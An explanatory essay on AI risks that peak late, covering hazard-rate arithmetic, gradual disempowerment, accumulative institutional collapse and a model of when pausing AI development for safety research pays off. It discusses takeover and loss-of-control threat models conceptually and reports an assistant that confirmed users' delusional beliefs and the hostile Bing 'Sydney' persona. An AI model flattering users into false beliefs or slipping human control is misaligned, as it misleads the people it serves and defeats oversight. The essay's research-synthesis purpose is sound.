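# When to Act on AI Risks That Grow Slowly and Peak Late

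## Risks that grow slowly and peak late

A late-peaking risk is unlikely to cause catastrophe at first, with most of the danger concentrated near the end of the period considered. Researchers suspect that several dangers from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) follow this pattern, including very capable systems escaping human control and a slow weakening of the institutions people rely on. Because little goes wrong in the early years, people have little to learn from and feel little pressure to act. By the time most of the danger arrives, a response may no longer have time to work. The tools for reasoning about this problem are older than AI. Engineers apply them to machine parts, demographers apply them to human lives, and economists have applied them to environmental catastrophes since the 1970s.

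### Hazard rates and how they add up

The basic quantity is the hazard rate, the chance per month or year that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. *Hazard Function*, a reference entry from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, gives it as h(t) = f(t) / [1 − F(t)], where f(t) is the probability density of failure at time t and F(t) is the probability of failure by that time. Dividing by 1 − F(t) limits the calculation to cases that have survived to time t. For example, an eighty-year-old's chance of dying within the year is a hazard rate. It is higher than a newborn's chance of dying at age eighty, because many newborns never reach that age.

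Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H. This total is not itself a probability, and it can exceed one. To turn it into a probability, consider survival. A hazard rate of λ over a very short interval dt leaves a chance of 1 − λdt of getting through that interval. Getting through the whole period means getting through every interval in turn, so these chances multiply, and as the intervals shrink their product approaches e^(−H). The probability of catastrophe is whatever remains:

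P = 1 − e^(−H)

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month for twelve months. The cumulative hazard, H, is 0.12, which the formula converts to a probability, P, of about 11 percent that catastrophe occurs within the year. H and P are nearly equal when H is small, but they diverge as H grows. A cumulative hazard of 1.386 gives a probability of 75 percent, and twice that hazard gives 94 percent.

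*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) calls the plot of the hazard rate against time the hazard curve. The area under it is the cumulative hazard. A flat curve and one that climbs steeply at the end can have the same area under them, and so the same overall probability of catastrophe. Planners can judge how bad the risk is from the overall probability, but they need the shape of the curve to see when the risk is highest.

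### A six-year example

Suppose the yearly hazard starts at 0.5 percent and doubles each year for six years.

| Year | Hazard in that year | Cumulative hazard so far | Probability of catastrophe so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.035 | 3.4% |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.075 | 7.2% |
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.155 | 14.4% |
| 6 | 0.160 | 0.315 | 27.0% |

The total hazard is 0.315, so the probability of catastrophe over the six years is about 27 percent. Half the hazard falls in the last year and only 11 percent in the first three. When the hazard doubles every year, the final year always holds at least half the total, however long the period, so it matters when and why the period ends. If the doubling continued, the hazard in year seven would be 0.32, more than in all six earlier years together.

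With a hazard that doubles in this way, the chance of no catastrophe in the first three years is about 97 percent, so three safe years are weak evidence about what follows. An observer who at first gave equal odds to this doubling hazard and to no danger at all should, after those three years, lower the probability of the doubling hazard only from 50 percent to about 49. If the hazard is doubling, the chance of catastrophe in the remaining three years is still 24 percent.

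If the same total hazard were instead spread evenly over six years, each year would carry a hazard of 0.0525. Three quiet years would then have a probability of 85 percent, making them somewhat better evidence of safety, and half the danger would have passed by the end of them. The risk from asteroids is also nearly constant, but far lower. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the hazard of human extinction from all natural causes is below one in 870,000 a year. At that constant rate, the risk over a century is about one in 8,700.

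*Timing of existential risk mitigation*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, contrasts asteroids with climate change, whose effects are likely to be only moderate in the near term but may be large in the long term. The entry adds that if climate change did cause very large damage within the next decade, the likely reason would be an unforeseen feedback effect rather than the build-up of warming from industrial emissions. A late-peaking risk can therefore cause serious harm early through a different mechanism, and work aimed at the main mechanism may not guard against it.

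A hazard can also rise more gradually than by doubling. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of economic growth and extinction risk under transformative AI, includes a case in which the hazard rises gradually as consumption grows. In one version it follows the logarithm of consumption, so exponential growth adds the same amount to the hazard every year. If a hazard climbs in equal steps from 1 to 6 over six years, 29 percent of the danger falls in the sixth year and another 29 percent in the first three years together. The danger still peaks late, but much less sharply, which removes most of the argument for treating the early years as nearly safe. Conclusions about when to act therefore depend heavily on the steepness of the curve, which for AI is largely a modelling choice.

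### State hazard and step hazard

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two sources of danger, state hazard and step hazard, that respond differently to speed. Applied to AI, state hazard accrues for each month spent with systems of a given capability. The longer people use a deployed model, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Asteroids also pose a state hazard. As the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* points out, the risk of a collision by 2030 is higher than the risk of one by 2029 because the exposure lasts longer. Step hazard accrues for each gain in capability, however fast developers make it. It comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows.

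Gan puts both into one equation for the hazard rate:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the most advanced model, and Ḟ is the speed at which it rises. State hazard per month is h(F), and step hazard per unit of capability gained is k(F). S is the stock of safety knowledge, scaled so that adding ln 2 (about 0.69) halves both hazards. If a lab takes twice as long to make the same capability gain, it spends twice as many months at each level, so its total state hazard doubles and its total step hazard stays the same, unless it uses the extra time to build up S. During a full pause, Ḟ is zero and step hazard stops. State hazard continues at the frozen level of capability. It falls as safety knowledge grows, a point *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also makes.

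In the pure state case, where the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that moving faster along the same path lowers the cumulative hazard, provided that later levels eventually become safe, because less time is spent at each dangerous level. Stopping forever at a level with any positive hazard makes catastrophe certain eventually. In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) fault much of the earlier literature for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe. But their 2024 version also contains the counterexample that matters most for AI, in which technology raises the hazard while protective policies and tools improve at a rate the speed-up doesn't affect. Faster technology then outpaces protection, and in their worked case the chance of long-term survival drops from positive to zero.

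It is unsettled how much of the danger from AI is step risk and how much is state risk. The EA Forum entry calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) goes further and treats the creation of the first artificial superintelligence as one spike, after which total risk probably stops rising, either because the catastrophe has happened or because the new system can prevent others. Gan assumes that each source contributes half the hazard. If nearly all the danger lies in the steps, slowing down does not reduce safety, but it improves safety only through the work that people do in the extra time. If much of the danger lies in the state, waiting at a dangerous level itself adds risk.

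### Two ways to peak late

A risk can peak late because harm accumulates until a system fails, as happens with machines. IEEE's *Failure Rate* describes a long middle life in which parts fail at a roughly constant rate, followed by a wear-out phase in which fatigue and corrosion push the rate up. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) proposes that AI could wear down a society in a similar way. On this accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions such as manipulation, disinformation, mass surveillance and the displacement of workers interact over time and weaken democratic institutions, markets and social trust. Under this hypothesis, once these are fragile enough, a modest shock sets off failures that spread from one to the next, and society cannot recover from the collapse. Gradual disempowerment is a similar hypothesis, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture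 and the state bit by bit as AI replaces them in each.

As institutions erode, the risk of collapse can rise even if shocks become no more frequent or severe. In a hypothetical example, serious shocks occur at a steady rate of one a decade. While institutions are sound, one shock in a hundred causes collapse, so the risk is 0.1 percent a year. After long erosion, one shock in two does, and the risk is fifty times higher, at 5 percent a year.

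Kasirzadeh contrasts the accumulative hypothesis with the decisive view, on which an existential catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines such a catastrophe as a single decisive moment. The two views are closer than they look because the accumulative story also has a final moment, but they differ over what made that moment fatal. The weak point of the accumulative hypothesis is that it depends on critical levels of damage, which Kasirzadeh leaves others to specify. Without them, it is hard to tell a society nearing collapse from one in temporary difficulty.

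Risk may also peak late without any earlier damage, if the hazard rises steeply with capability. Gan thinks more capable models are more likely to have goals that differ from what their developers wanted, and are also harder to contain. Gan's scenario, based on judgments from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, covers the 18 months from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, without regulation, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. The hazard rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 a month, and a month at that final rate would carry a 70 percent chance of catastrophe.

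That roughly 250-fold climb is the product of two increases. The hazard per unit of capability rises ninefold over the period. The pace of capability gains rises 28-fold, because computing power keeps growing and each stronger model speeds up the research that leads to its successor. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the last 3 months. So although the scenario ends in catastrophe three times out of four, the first 15 months would pass without one about 71 percent of the time.

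The 75 percent is a judgment, not a measurement, and Gan chose the curve that concentrates hazard in the upper half of the capability range. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds the same concentration in the last 3 months, but it uses the same calibration, so it adds no independent support. Gan also cites much lower estimates of the danger. The group Samotsvety Forecasting put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers found medians of 5 to 10 percent. A lower total would scale the whole hazard curve down without changing where it peaks.

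### Slow compared with what

Eighteen months is a short time, but whether a risk counts as slow depends on the lead time, the time from the first detectable sign of a danger to a working countermeasure. A risk that builds over thirty years gives ample warning if the remedy takes two years and almost none if it takes twenty-five. In the six-year example, suppose the lead time is three years and the response begins at the start of year three, when the hazard reaches 2 percent a year. The countermeasure is ready at the start of year six, when the hazard is 16 percent a year and people have already faced nearly half the total danger without protection.

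Gan's scenario, which caps the hazard at 0.0492 a month, is tighter still. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be about 57 times that cap, so safety research must halve it about 5.8 times. If the lab put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them would take at least 17.2 months. If development runs at full speed, the hazard crosses the cap at month 13.1, when ordinary safety research would have achieved about 1.6 halvings. The other 4.2 would take roughly a year even at the fastest possible rate, but full-speed development would finish in less than five months. A lab that waited until the hazard reached the cap would therefore have to hold development back for many months. These figures depend on a fitted value for how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured in units of hazard.

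Acting late would matter less if the damage could be repaired. When people respond slowly to a recoverable accident, they lose money and perhaps lives, but they can still find the cause, change the rules and respond better next time. Gan defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and the collapse Kasirzadeh describes is also unrecoverable, so neither allows a second attempt. Protection that arrives in month 19 does not reduce the hazard in month 18. Until the catastrophe happens, there will be no past catastrophes to count, whether the hazard is negligible or rising fast.

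Acting early means acting on weak evidence, and a poor measure can become entrenched, but waiting for strong evidence may mean acting too late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research prepared with guidance from over 100 experts, calls this the evidence dilemma.

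## Which AI risks may build slowly, and what has been measured

Weak evidence is a particular problem for harms with no obvious beginning. A cyberattack leaves damaged systems behind, but a citizen whose vote counts for slightly less than it did ten years ago may notice nothing. Gradual disempowerment and Kasirzadeh's accumulative account both describe how AI could cause such harm, the first through people's shrinking influence and the second through weakening institutions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists gradual loss of control as a catastrophic risk separate from the three that leading developers typically test for: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, and a sudden loss of control.

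### How people could lose influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. It puts more weight on a less visible influence, these systems' need for human labour and thought. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content, whatever its leaders would prefer. If AI systems can do the same work more cheaply, that reason weakens. This could happen even if no AI system sought power and every system did exactly what its user asked.

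In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), and workers have received about 60 percent of GDP for over a century. Most production therefore responds to what people want to buy, and they pay for it largely with money they earn by working. Competition could undo this arrangement, because a firm that hands decisions to AI may be able to undercut one that keeps people in charge, which would force its rivals to follow. Workers who expect automation have less reason to train, and employers have less reason to train them, which makes the switch to AI even more likely. As wages shrink relative to the economy, people's spending directs a smaller share of output.

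People might still live well in such an economy, on dividends or payments from the state. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people keep their wealth but lose influence. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become too expensive even though the economy looks rich.

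Early signs could be misleading. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simplified model in which the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. A government that relied on falling wages as its warning sign would get no warning early in the period.

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as ideas and customs that spread by copying. Until recently these could not spread without people, which put a rough limit on how harmful they could become, because a creed that ruined its followers tended to die out with their communities. AI systems that write, recommend and read each other's output could remove that limit. A small early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote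 about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company. The harm was slight, but the pattern spread partly because AI models reproduce it easily.

The closest precedent for a state that no longer needs its citizens is the rentier state, which gets its revenue from oil or similar sources rather than from taxing its citizens, and can more easily ignore them. If most tax revenue came from AI companies' profits, many other governments would be in the same position. Even a dictator today needs police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders, and automated forces would weaken that check. AI surveillance could also help a government break up protests before they grow.

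The table lists signs that might appear if this account is right. Kulveit and colleagues give no timetable, so the order of the signs is an inference from their argument.

| System | Early signs | Late signs | Where reversal becomes hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI makes more business decisions; firms invest less in training staff | Labour's share of income nears zero; basic goods become dearer while output booms | People earn and own too little for strikes and boycotts to have an effect |
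| Culture | More AI-made content; more people with AI companions and advisers | AI systems produce material mainly for one another | Ideas can spread without human followers |
| State | Officials lean on AI to draft laws and advise on policy | Most revenue comes from AI profits; citizens cannot follow the law without AI help | Security forces no longer depend on people who can refuse orders |

Losses in one system make the others harder to defend. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence laws and public attitudes, and companies that grow rich by replacing workers with AI could do the same. A remedy in one system can also move the problem to another. If a government taxes AI companies to pay every citizen an income, citizens escape poverty but come to rely on a state that no longer depends on their taxes.

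Kulveit and colleagues also use this point to answer the objection that people would notice what was happening and stop it. People would have to act through politics and public debate, where they would be losing influence too. This is a good reason to expect resistance to be difficult, but nobody has estimated how strong these links between systems are, so we can't conclude that resistance would fail.

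A gradual loss of control to AI could still happen quickly by ordinary standards. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50 percent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He places most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. This is one person's judgment, but if he is right, the whole process could take less time than some countries need to reform a pension system.

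*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes delegating decisions to AI from disempowerment, because people who delegate may keep the right to overrule the system, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. It defines disempowerment as permanent only once people have lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of restoring it. A hospital that lets AI plan its shifts but keeps staff who can do the job could go back to planning them itself within a week. If it dismissed those staff ten years ago, it can't, even though its board has the same legal powers. Losing the skills and staff needed to take a task back may be a better warning sign than heavy use of AI.

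### How moderate harms could end in collapse

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative account with a scenario that begins with seemingly separate problems, such as convincing fake videos, hacked household devices and spyware aimed at opposition politicians. Over the years, these problems make one another worse. By 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent of people control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. Rival blocs led by the United States and China run separate financial and technological systems, and people can no longer easily tell genuine records from fakes.

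In Kasirzadeh's scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Financial markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too divided and distrustful to restore order, and governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh invented the figures to illustrate the mechanism, so they are not forecasts.

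In this account, the main indicator is how well institutions recover from shocks. If society becomes less able to correct itself as damage accumulates, power grids, markets and public trust should take longer to return to normal after shocks of the same size. Kasirzadeh expects partial recoveries, so one good year would not show that the trend had reversed. The trend becomes hard to reverse once the forces that normally calm a crisis can no longer contain it.

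One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 became a global emergency. Tighter connection explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. Societies did recover from the pandemic. Sienicki and Sienicki treat the failure to recover as a separate claim that needs its own argument. Kasirzadeh also offers a weaker version of the hypothesis that is easier to defend, in which the accumulated harms end in a catastrophe, but not necessarily an existential one.

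Kasirzadeh's accumulative account predicts that institutions will visibly deteriorate. In the milder form of gradual disempowerment, institutions may work better than ever, with less crime, efficient public services and strong growth, while people have less and less influence over them. A decade of prosperity and order would count against the accumulative account but hardly at all against gradual disempowerment, so gradual disempowerment is much harder to test.

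### Indicators of lost influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose economic, cultural and political measures to track the process. Economists could estimate AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, count the major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and record how much money these systems spend without supervision. For culture, researchers could measure how much widely read or watched material is still created by people, as a proportion of the total, and how many people have close relationships with AI. The political measures include the complexity of legislation and AI's role in courts, security forces and lobbying, which turns economic power into political power.

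These are still proposals, and they share a weakness. A simple count of AI use would not distinguish a member of parliament who gains influence by using AI to understand a 900-page bill from one who gives up influence by letting AI decide how to vote. Kulveit and colleagues list this distinction as an open research question. They also leave open the levels at which human influence becomes critically weak, so even good data would not yet show where to set a trigger for action.

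Labour's share of GDP has a long record and has been stable, so a large fall would stand out. But it could miss people losing real control over decisions, which is an important part of the change. A company might keep paying its managers for years after they had begun to do little more than approve an AI system's recommendations.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured a narrower risk, that conversations with an AI assistant could leave individual users with false beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Two of the four researchers work at the AI company Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study covered 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025.

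Sharma and colleagues looked for three kinds of potential harm. In reality distortion, the assistant may give users a false picture of the world. In value judgment distortion, users let the assistant decide what is right or wrong. In action distortion, they hand over decisions or actions that should reflect their own values, such as what to write to a partner during a break-up.

A small AI model first filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical tasks, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. To protect privacy, the researchers studied summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of reading individual ones.

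The larger model rated the potential for reality distortion as severe in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. A conversation qualified if, for example, the assistant confirmed a delusional belief. In one pattern, users described elaborate plots against them and Claude responded with words such as "CONFIRMED". Severe potential for the other two kinds of distortion was rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development.

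These ratings measure only the potential for harm, so the researchers searched separately for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048 percent of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018 percent. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

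Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at these rates, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. For this calculation, they assume that other assistants resemble Claude, although they expect the rates to differ considerably between companies.

The exact percentages are less certain than the general finding that severe cases are rare. More than 95 percent of the larger model's ratings fell within one step of the human rating. This is a loose standard on a four-step scale, because a conversation that a person rated moderate and the model rated severe would still count as a match. Small errors also have a large effect on rare categories. If the model wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, about two thirds of its severe cases would be mistakes. Other errors could make the count too low, since the first filter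 missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise estimates.

### The rising trend in user feedback

One week of conversations cannot show whether the problem is growing, so Sharma and colleagues also sampled over 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. Anthropic keeps this feedback for longer than ordinary conversations. The share of these interactions with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

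The researchers do not know why the rates rose. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 at about the time of the increase, but the rise took several months rather than coming in a single jump. Users also discussed more personal subjects over the year, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the rates rose within those subjects as well. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable users may have started to leave ratings. Better models may also have given users fewer simple errors to complain about, which would make troubling personal conversations a larger share of the feedback even if ordinary conversations had not changed.

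The feedback data and the December sample cannot go on one graph, because the December figures measure the level in ordinary use, while the feedback shows a trend among the minority of users who choose to rate their conversations. Signs of actual harm in the feedback also rose in the summer of 2025 and then fell towards the end of the year. Neither source gives a measured growth rate that a planner could project forward.

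The ratings give some evidence about whether people would notice losing control over their own judgment. Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, and they also rated conversations more favourably than average when they appeared to have adopted a false belief. Their ratings were well below average when there were signs that they had acted against their own values. People seem to recognise that they have sent a message they shouldn't have more easily than that they have adopted a false belief. This modestly supports the idea that people can lose some kinds of influence without complaining.

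### From single conversations to whole societies

The study is far from a test of gradual disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation separately and could not follow one person over several months, let alone a labour market or a parliament. Their definition also leaves out much of the hypothesis. It counts people as disempowered if their beliefs are inaccurate, or if their judgments or actions do not fit their values. It explicitly excludes people who see their situation clearly and act on their values but have no influence on the world around them.

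Those people are central to the larger hypothesis. A translator might lose her work to AI, understand exactly why, campaign for new rules and get nowhere. Her conversations with Claude could be accurate and helpful throughout, and the study would find nothing wrong with them. Software development, which makes up about 40 percent of Claude's use, has some of the lowest rates of potential distortion. But AI can also take over paid work in that field, and an honest and competent assistant might do so fastest. A low rate of distortion is therefore little reassurance that people are keeping control of the economy or the state, and a much higher rate would not establish that whole societies were losing it.

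Sharma and colleagues suggest one way the individual harm could lead to the larger one. Before AI systems compete with people on their own, they will probably work with people in teams that compete against people working without AI. The teams may win because they are faster. If the AI has also shaped their members' judgments, more of what the economy and culture produce would reflect values that those members do not really hold. To test this, researchers would need to compare the work of such teams with that of unaided people and track whose work employers and audiences prefer. The conversation study did not attempt that comparison.

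### Would people resist?

Even if the pressures are real, people may push back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts contain only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss of influence makes the next more likely. They leave out balancing feedback, in which a change provokes a reaction against it. For example, workers can organise and voters can turn against a government. Jedlička's precedents are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of 1830 to 1834, when rioters destroyed threshing machines. More recent examples include the Writers Guild of America's demand for protective rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

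People can also react before the harm arrives. A rumour can start a run on a healthy bank because savers act on what they expect. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could likewise cause upheaval before anyone builds it. If so, the public might start responding to a late-peaking risk while the risk is still low, and a warning shot could make that response start even earlier.

Jedlička is right that neither account gives resistance a large role, but goes too far in claiming that both contain only reinforcing feedback. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and mentions balancing feedback that can contain a crisis. Kasirzadeh also describes citizens opposing surveillance, though this makes matters worse because governments respond with more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and explain why automated security forces might defeat it. Their proposed remedies,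 which include new taxes and compulsory human oversight, depend on people still being able to act. The disagreement is over how strong resistance would be and whether it would come in time.

A hypothetical example shows why timing matters. Suppose AI does 5 percent of a country's work today and its share doubles every two years, reaching 80 percent in year eight. If resistance begins in year four, when the share is 20 percent, and halves the pace of change, AI reaches 80 percent in year twelve. The four-year delay helps only if people use it to secure lasting protections. Suppose instead that people start to organise in year six, when the share is 40 percent, and need two years to prepare a general strike. By the time they strike, they do only a fifth of the work, so employers can manage without them far more easily.

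The historical record offers more evidence that resistance can delay a technology than that it can halt one. Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that today's protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. The precedents also come from a time when employers still needed workers and the state still needed soldiers. No population has yet had to bargain when its government and employers needed neither its labour nor its obedience. Rentier states come closest, but even they need people to staff their security forces. Resistance may also meet growing opposition from other citizens, because more people will depend on AI companies for their living as the industry expands. Jedlička expects these people to form a bloc that defends the industry.

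Jedlička also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government tightly controls its economy, so AI may spread differently in each. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that countries which hold back may fall behind, leaving the most power with states whose people have the least say. That could happen, but a country that held back would also keep working institutions and people who know how to run them without AI, and others could learn from it if they wanted to change course.

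Researchers could gather evidence on this dispute well before either side's predictions fully play out by tracking what strikes, protests and elections achieve in the industries and countries where AI has spread furthest. Lasting concessions that campaigns there kept winning would support Jedlička's objection, while a decline in what they won as employers and governments came to need people less would be evidence of the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

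## How much a month of safety work is worth early and late

Gathering evidence of this kind takes years, and the harm from waiting depends on what safety work could have achieved in that time. Nobody has quantified this for a gradual loss of influence. For a loss of control over AI within about eighteen months, Gan has built a model that values each month of delay by the cumulative hazard it removes. The model comes from a single-author preprint, and Gan used AI software to derive the algebra and write the code, then checked the output, so the exact figures warrant caution. But the model is simple enough to show which assumptions make early work worth more than late work, and by how much.

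### How safety knowledge builds up

Gan models one laboratory. At full speed, it uses half of its computing power to make models more capable, 45 percent to serve paying customers and 5 percent for safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months. Safety research adds to S, the stock of safety knowledge. A method that researchers discover in month 2 still protects people in month 18, so earlier discoveries can reduce danger over more months.

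When safety research gets its usual 5 percent of the lab's computing power, a month of it adds 0.0861 to S, which removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Extra computing power speeds up learning, but with diminishing returns. Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, because the lab learns from the models it already runs. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power that goes to safety. If the lab moves all its capability research to safety, that share rises elevenfold, but learning becomes only 2.16 times as fast. If the lab used every computer for safety research, learning would be 2.74 times as fast.

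Gan fitted the 8.3 percent to an estimate by the AI Futures Project. Gan reports that the project judged the 75 percent risk at full speed would fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats this arrangement as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start, with computing power held constant, and solves for the rate of learning that would lower the risk from 75 percent to 40 percent. If the 40 percent estimate is too optimistic, the 8.3 percent is too high.

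### The value of one month

Suppose the lab stops improving its models for a month but continues its safety research, then resumes the same development path at the same pace. The month adds an amount of knowledge, m, which multiplies every later hazard by e^(−m). Gan calls the hazard still ahead A. When m is small, e^(−m) is close to 1 − m, so the added knowledge reduces the hazard by about m times A.

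Against this stands w, the state hazard of the current model, which adds up for another month. The net value of the month is

v = mA − w

At the start of the period, A is the whole cumulative hazard of 1.386, and the first model has a state hazard of only 0.00235 a month. The value of a month is therefore 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235 = 0.117. Pausing for one month at that point would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 72 percent.

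Each further month is worth somewhat less, because earlier months have already reduced the hazard. Gan calculates that a 12-month pause at the start is worth 7.48 months valued at the opening rate. The pause lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.875, from 1.386 to 0.511, which corresponds to the 40 percent risk that Gan fitted the model to produce. Exposure during the pause adds only 0.018.

Gan's formulas also give the value of a month at later dates, if safety research keeps its usual share of computing power:

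| Month | Hazard still ahead (A) | Saving from a month's research (mA) | Hazard of standing still (w) | Net value (v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 6 | 1.344 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.048 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 16 | 0.914 | 0.079 | 0.088 | −0.009 |
| 17 | 0.661 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value of a one-month pause for safety research falls to zero at month 15.9 of 18, and after that the pause adds more danger than the research removes. About two thirds of the danger still lies ahead at that point, so a month of research still saves about two thirds of what it saved at the start. The main change is in the hazard of the model the lab would keep during the pause, which is by then about 34 times that of the first model.

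A month of safety work still has three quarters of its original value after a year, but loses the rest in the next four months. Someone who watched only the first year would conclude that postponing a pause does little harm, and would then have very little time to change course. Faster learning moves the turning point only slightly. The value stays positive until month 16.7 if the lab shifts its capability research to safety during the pause, and until month 14.8 if it gives all its computers to customers instead.

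The turning point does not depend on how likely catastrophe is. A and w both scale with the overall level of danger, so if full speed carried a 10 percent risk instead of 75, a pause would still stop helping at month 15.9. It would achieve less, because the first month would lower the probability from 10 percent to about 9.2. People who accept the same curve and the same rate of learning can therefore agree on when a pause is too late, even if they disagree about the size of the danger.

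### When to take a year-long pause

A lab that can pause only once, for 12 months, has to choose when to start. It might wait for two reasons. Stronger models could make safety research more productive, either by helping with it or by being better objects of study. And some of what researchers learn about weak models may not carry over to strong ones. Gan compares four cases in which the lab moves its capability research to safety for the year.

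| Safety research by the end of the period | Early knowledge | Best month to start | Cut in risk if the pause starts at once | Cut in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As productive as at the start | Keeps its full value | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as productive | Keeps its full value | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| As productive as at the start | Loses half its value | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
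| Three times as productive | Loses half its value | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only when research becomes more productive and early knowledge also fades. Even then the gain is modest, as a pause at month 9.2 leaves a risk of 27 percent instead of 30. One reason is that capability stays low for most of the period. By month 9.2, research is only about 22 percent more productive than at the start, and 57 percent of what the lab learns that month survives to the end, compared with 50 percent of what it learns in month 0. Waiting that long also loses little protection, because only about 6 percent of the danger has passed.

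Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to the truth, so it helps to compare the losses from guessing wrong. If a lab pauses at once but research improves and early knowledge fades, it gives up 3 percentage points of risk reduction. If it waits until month 9.2 and neither happens, Gan's formula gives a reduction of 51 points instead of 60, a loss of about 9. A planner who thought the two situations equally likely would do better to pause at once.

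This preference is weaker in a slower scenario. When Gan reran the model with a 36-month period, fading knowledge alone moved the best start to month 21.3, although the gain from waiting was only about 1 point. With more productive research as well, the best start was month 26.1 and the gain from waiting rose to 6 points. In the AI Futures Project's forecasts, the median length of this period ranges from 9 to 18 months, but the upper tail extends to several years.

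### The same year of delay under different rules

One of the AI Futures Project's proposals for slowing development is a cap on risk. As Gan describes it, third-party assessors would judge how much existential risk each frontier company creates, and no company could exceed a fixed amount, for example 1 percent a month. Gan's ceiling of 0.0492 a month, divided among three companies, is about 1.6 percent each. When the hazard reaches the ceiling, the lab slows down just enough to stay below it and moves the freed computing power to safety research.

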